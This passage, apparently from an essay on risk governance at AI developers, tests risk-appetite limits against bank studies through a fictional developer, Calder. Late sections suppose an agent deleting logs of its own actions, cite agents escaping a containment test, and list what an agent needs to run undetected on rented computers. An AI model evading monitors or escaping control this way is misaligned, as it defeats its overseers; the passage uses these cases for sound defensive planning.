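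Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver so that companies could discuss safety, while OpenAI's Sam Altman said that safety work did not need to wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted for *AI & Antitrust* (2026) opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. Their position seems right for most of what developers need, since companies in many industries share information about hazards and write safety standards together without breaking the law. An agreement on release dates might not be legal without an exemption, but an exemption could protect a cartel that had stopped caring about safety.

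A government could avoid the antitrust problem by imposing the same limit on every developer, because companies that obey a law are not making an agreement with each other. A company that stops selling on its own is not making one either, so the antitrust dispute gives Calder no reason to keep selling a product that has breached its own limit.

On the fourth working day after Calder's breach, a rival launches a cheaper hiring tool. The head of the hiring product asks the board to raise the stop level from 2 points to 2.5, and points out that employers who leave Calder may switch to a tool with a larger gap. The directors ask whether anyone has measured the rival's gap, and nobody has. They refuse to raise the limit. The risk committee grants a 30-day exception for existing customers, bars new ones until the retrained model passes, and publishes the 2.5 figure and the exception's end date.

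## Testing whether the framework changes decisions

Calder's directors refused to raise a limit and stopped selling the hiring product to new customers. This may not show that the framework works, because directors who spend months writing limits probably cared about the harm already and might have acted the same way without limits. Researchers who study banks face the same problem.

### What the bank studies found

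Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, examined 72 of America's 100 largest banking groups, which held 78 per cent of the banking system's assets. They used company filings from 1994 to 2009 to score each group's risk management on six measures, four about the chief risk officer's position and power and two about how experienced and active the board's risk committee was. They measured tail risk as the average fall in a group's share price on the worst 5 per cent of trading days in a year, which was typically 4.7 per cent.

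Groups that scored one standard deviation higher, a fairly ordinary gap, had 5.4 per cent less tail risk the following year, so the typical fall would have been about 4.4 per cent instead of 4.7. When Ellul and Yerramilli compared each group only with itself in other years, the difference was 13.2 per cent. In 2007 and 2008, groups that had scored one standard deviation higher before the crisis had 10.6 per cent less tail risk and fewer bad loans. These reductions are useful but too small to make a reckless bank safe.

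Aebi, Sabato and Schmid (2012), in *Risk management, corporate governance, and bank performance in the financial crisis*, asked whether it matters whom the chief risk officer reports to. They collected data on 372 American banks but tested reporting lines at only 85, whose shares lost an average of 26 per cent between July 2007 and December 2008. Other things being equal, banks whose risk officer reported to the board did about 24 percentage points better than banks with neither this arrangement nor a risk officer who reported to the chief executive. Banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive did about 28 points worse. The first group had only seven banks and the second only six, so a few unusual banks could account for much of the gap.

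Simply having a risk officer among the top executives made no measurable difference. Banks with a risk committee did worse than others unless the committee met often. Aebi and colleagues estimated that it had to meet six or seven times a year to cancel the disadvantage, and the average committee met four times.

Neither study tested risk appetite statements. Gontarek and Belghitar tested them in *Risk governance*, a study of American banking groups that adopted stricter standards after regulators intervened. They found a "profound association" between boards' risk appetite practices and both performance and tail risk, and groups that adopted the practices performed significantly better. In *Examining Risk Governance Practices in Global Financial Institutions*, Gontarek (2019) found that firms seem to monitor their total risk better after adopting a statement. He also saw signs that passing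 the risk appetite down to business units may improve conduct. The conduct finding is the most relevant to Calder, because a bank's misconduct often hurts its customers, but it is also the most tentative.

### Cautious banks may choose strong risk officers

A cautious board may appoint a powerful risk officer and also avoid dangerous investments. The bank will then have a strong risk department and small losses, even if the department did nothing to limit those losses. Ellul and Yerramilli found evidence of this kind of selection. The banking groups with the most tail risk during the 1998 Russian financial crisis had weaker risk management over the next decade, and they did not strengthen it more than other groups did.

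Selection can also hide a benefit. A bank that plans to trade heavily in derivatives has reason to hire strong risk staff, and groups with larger derivatives businesses did score higher. A simple comparison could then make good risk staff look useless, or even harmful.

Comparing a group with itself over time removes the effect of constant caution, but not the effect of a board that becomes frightened, sells risky assets and promotes the risk officer in the same year. Ellul and Yerramilli therefore predicted each group's score from the improvements that other groups of similar size had made between 1998 and 2000, which a later change in one board's attitude could not have caused. The link with lower tail risk remained. This is reasonable evidence that risk management itself helped, although groups of similar size may also share lines of business that affect their losses. Aebi and colleagues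 had no comparable method. Regulators were also pressing the banks in Gontarek and Belghitar's study to hold more capital, which could have made them safer with or without a risk appetite statement.

Even a perfect study of banks would not show what would happen at an AI developer. Share prices measure losses to shareholders, but Calder's investors could do well in a year when its model harmed a million job applicants. Board Agenda (2018) notes that Goldman Sachs's risk tools helped it contain its own losses on subprime mortgages but gave managers no information about its conflicts of interest with clients. Researchers could compare dozens of banks before and after a crisis, but there are only about a dozen large AI developers and no AI catastrophe to study. Ziosi and colleagues found that companies and researchers have made only limited use of established risk methods for advanced AI. Ziosi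 and colleagues kept their survey manageable by leaving out monitoring and review.

The bank studies do make it more plausible that independent people can restrain staff who have short-term incentives. Ellul and Yerramilli argue that traders whose bonuses depend on short-term results need such restraint, and product managers with release targets have a similar incentive. But Ellul (2015) concluded in a research review, *The Role of Risk Management in Corporate Governance*, that strong risk management restrains tail risk when it fits the firm's business model and culture, so Calder could copy a bank's committees and get little benefit.

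### The charge that it is all ritual

In *The risk management of nothing* (2009), Michael Power, an accounting professor at the London School of Economics, blames an "impoverished" idea of risk appetite for part of the intellectual failure behind the financial crisis. He was criticising enterprise risk management, which is meant to let an organisation deal with all its risks together instead of department by department (Eight to Late, *The illusion of enterprise risk management*, 2012).

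Power argues that a risk appetite emerges from continuing arguments within the organisation, about values as well as measurements, rather than being a number a board can simply choose. Risk departments instead follow what he calls the "logic of the audit trail", concentrating on work that leaves a record. They also confine that work to their own organisation, although the crisis spread through connections between firms. This provides security that is limited at best and illusory at worst. Calder's bias team used to work this way, sending quarterly reports to a mailing list.

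Other critics describe how risk appetite becomes a ritual. Davies (2018), in *Operational Risk Appetite*, says that many firms combine official guidance with a risk matrix without considering their own objectives. Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu (2019), in *A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of ‘Risk Appetite’*, warn that if staff doubt the measurements, firms may enforce limits loosely and gradually exceed them. Limits may also encourage managers to take risks that nobody measures. Marshall and colleagues still consider risk appetite a valuable tool that needs further development.

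Norman Marks, a former head of internal audit at several large companies, objects to the concept of risk appetite itself. In *Revisiting the Concept of Risk Appetite* (2022), he argues that leaders should manage the business rather than "a list of potential harms", because such a list doesn't show whether a risk is worth taking. In an earlier column, he pointed out that nobody can define in advance every risk that staff will face, especially when conditions keep changing.

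His first objection makes sense when a company risks its own money. A shop that limits theft to 1 per cent of sales might wrongly reject a very profitable branch where theft would reach 2 per cent. But Calder's managers should not treat harm to job applicants as an ordinary business cost, because Calder gets the revenue and the applicants bear the harm. His second objection is correct and gives companies a reason to revise their limits and keep looking for new dangers, but they can still set limits on the dangers they know about.

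The best reply to Power is a practical one from the World Economic Forum's *Why bank boards should set risk appetites* (2014), which points out that directors cannot see all the risk managers take, so they need a standard to hold managers to. It also cites research linking more independent boards with worse results in the financial crisis, which suggests that independence alone is not enough. In *Artefacts of risk management*, Power later described practitioners as sometimes resisting the pressure to make everything auditable and sometimes giving in. If the outcome varies, a reviewer can check whether practitioners at a particular company have resisted or given in.

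The bank studies provide evidence on some of these objections. Ellul and Yerramilli tested whether banks appoint powerless risk managers to satisfy supervisors, and their results suggest that the average large bank does not. The groups with higher scores also earned more on their assets, which is some evidence against Marks's worry that managing harms distracts from the business. Aebi and colleagues' result on committees that seldom meet fits Power's account better. None of the studies tests Power's point about connections between firms, or whether a company should set limits on harm to outsiders.

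### Five questions for a reviewer

The Financial Stability Board wants internal auditors or another independent assessor to judge a bank's framework at least once a year, including its effect on pay and decisions. Marks likes this recommendation because it goes beyond checking compliance. A director or outside reviewer could ask an AI developer the following questions.

| Question | Evidence to ask for | Failing answer |
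|---|---|---|
| Has a limit ever stopped or changed a decision? | First and final proposals for every release and large contract in the past two years | Only the wording changed |
| Did effort move when estimates moved? | Staff and computing power for each harm, before and six months after each large change in its estimate | The estimate tripled and the budget stayed the same |
| Did limits loosen as they came near? | Every change to a limit, test or assumption, with the measured risk on that date | Most changes gave managers more room just when they needed it |
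| Did past forecasts match incidents? | Dated forecasts that the forecasters cannot edit, and the incident log | Nobody wrote the forecasts down |
| Does each harm have an owner and an auditor? | One name for each, and the last thing each of them rejected | A committee, or the same name twice |

Managers can manufacture an example of a changed decision by proposing something absurd and letting the risk officer reject it. The reviewer should therefore ask how much the company lost in sales or time from each changed decision. OpenAI's pause on Astra in August 2026 would pass this test because it stopped valuable work. If no limit has ever changed a decision, the staff may be careful or the limits may be too loose. To find out which, the reviewer can ask what the company would have to do to breach each limit.

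A reviewer can use the second question to find a company that updates its estimates but not its plans. Suppose Calder's risk office decides that the original yearly chance of losing control was 1 in 270, not 1 in 1,000. (This and the figures that follow are invented.) Under its staffing formula, Calder then needs 181 new people working on loss of control instead of 115. If it still has 115 six months later, the reviewer should ask what Calder did instead of adding people, such as restricting its agents. Calder fails this question if it answers that it is waiting for next year's budget.

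For the third question, the dates of changes matter more than the explanations for them, because each change usually has a respectable reason. Lehman raised its limits, while JPMorgan and Silicon Valley Bank changed how they measured risk. Suppose a developer made eight changes in two years, six of them when measured risk was within a fifth of the limit. The timing alone proves little, since people naturally review a limit when risk gets close to it. But if all six changes gave managers more room under the limit, the reviewer should ask to see the risk calculated by the old method.

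The last question is the quickest to check. The reviewer calls the owner of each harm without warning and asks what the current limit is. Some owners will not know the limit, and a few may not know that they are responsible for that harm.

### Comparing forecasts with events

Answering the fourth question requires back-testing, or comparing past forecasts with what happened. A bank's model might predict that trading losses will exceed a certain figure on one day in 100. If the model is right, the bank should see two or three such days in a year of 250 trading days. If it sees ten, the model is almost certainly wrong, because that many would occur by chance in fewer than one year in 1,000.

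Calder can do the same for fraud. Suppose its staff predicted 20,000 successful frauds this year, but complaints and a survey of victims indicate 26,000. Criminals may have made 500,000 attempts, as expected, but the safeguards stopped only 94.8 per cent of them instead of 96. Or the safeguards may have stopped the expected 96 per cent, but of 650,000 attempts. Calder needs better filters in the first case and more capacity to remove criminals' accounts in the second, so it should forecast the number of attempts and the safeguards' failure rate separately.

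For biased rankings, the bias team predicts the error-rate gap before each update and measures it on real applications a month later. If it predicted 1.8 points and finds 2.5, it knows that its pre-release test is missing something.

This hardly works for catastrophes. Calder's staff put the original yearly chance of losing control at 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 10,000. Suppose the directors consider the three equally likely, so each starts with a 33.3 per cent chance of being right. Ten years without a disaster should reduce the chance that the most worried group is right only to 31.3 per cent:

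0.99¹⁰ ÷ (0.99¹⁰ + 0.999¹⁰ + 0.9999¹⁰) = 0.313

The average estimate barely changes, from about 1 in 270 a year to 1 in 286. Calder would need about 30,000 years without a disaster to show with 95 per cent confidence that the annual chance is below the directors' limit of 1 in 10,000. Pooling the records of twelve similar developers would reduce this to 2,500 years. By then the models would have changed thousands of times, and a year without a disaster using an old model is weak evidence about a new one.

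Calder can at least test the forecasters. Over two years, its risk staff might list 40 events and give each a 1-in-10 chance of happening, such as a new jailbreak that takes more than a day to fix. About four should happen. If 11 do, the staff are underestimating risks, and the directors should distrust their other low figures. A good score is less informative, because someone can be right about jailbreaks and badly wrong about loss of control.

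### What near misses can supply

A near miss is an event that could have led to a disaster but did not. Near misses are more common than disasters, and they provide evidence about individual steps on the way to one. Calder's estimate of 1 in 1,000 multiplied three guesses of 1 in 10, one of which was the chance that agents would become able and inclined to evade supervision. If the monitoring program catches an agent deleting the record of its own actions, that guess should rise sharply. If it rises to near certainty and the other two stay the same, the yearly chance of disaster becomes about 1 in 100, a far larger change than ten quiet years would produce.

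Other companies' near misses count too. The attack on Hugging Face gave every developer evidence that agents can escape a test meant to contain them.

Calder sees only the violations it catches, so the risk office secretly plants 30 fake ones in the agents' records. The monitoring program finds 18 of them, or 60 per cent. If it catches real violations at the same rate, the 12 it found this year imply about 20 in total, including eight that nobody noticed. The true total may be higher, because staff can only plant the kinds of violation they have thought of.

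The number of reported near misses is a poor target for managers. It rises when staff report them more honestly, and a manager who earns a bonus for reducing it can do so by discouraging reports.

### Starting from the disaster

In a reverse stress test, a company assumes that a ruinous outcome has happened and works back to what would have allowed it. Silicon Valley Bank could have started from its own closure, asked what would make depositors withdraw their money within two days, and identified its uninsured deposits and bond losses. Power suggests that risk managers could learn from business continuity planning, which prepares organisations to keep working through a disruption.

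Calder's risk office starts by supposing that one of the company's agents has been running on rented computers outside Calder for a week without anyone noticing. The staff list what the agent would have needed and then check whether each condition already holds.

| What the agent would have needed (invented) | Does this hold today? |
|---|---|
| A copy of the model's files | No; only two engineers can read them |
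| A connection to outside computers | Yes; some agents download software |
| A way to pay for the computers | Yes; a payment key is in a shared folder |
| A week before anyone saw the bill | Yes; the finance team checks bills monthly |

Calder thought it had four barriers, but only the restriction on the model's files remains. One of the two engineers has asked to let an agent manage those files to save time. On its own, the request looked harmless and would probably have passed. The risk officer now refuses it and has the payment key removed from the shared folder.

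A reverse stress test does not estimate how likely the disaster is. People can trace only the routes they can imagine, and they tend to stop once they have found one convincing story. The risk office therefore gives the same outcome to a second team, including two outside security researchers, without showing them the first table.
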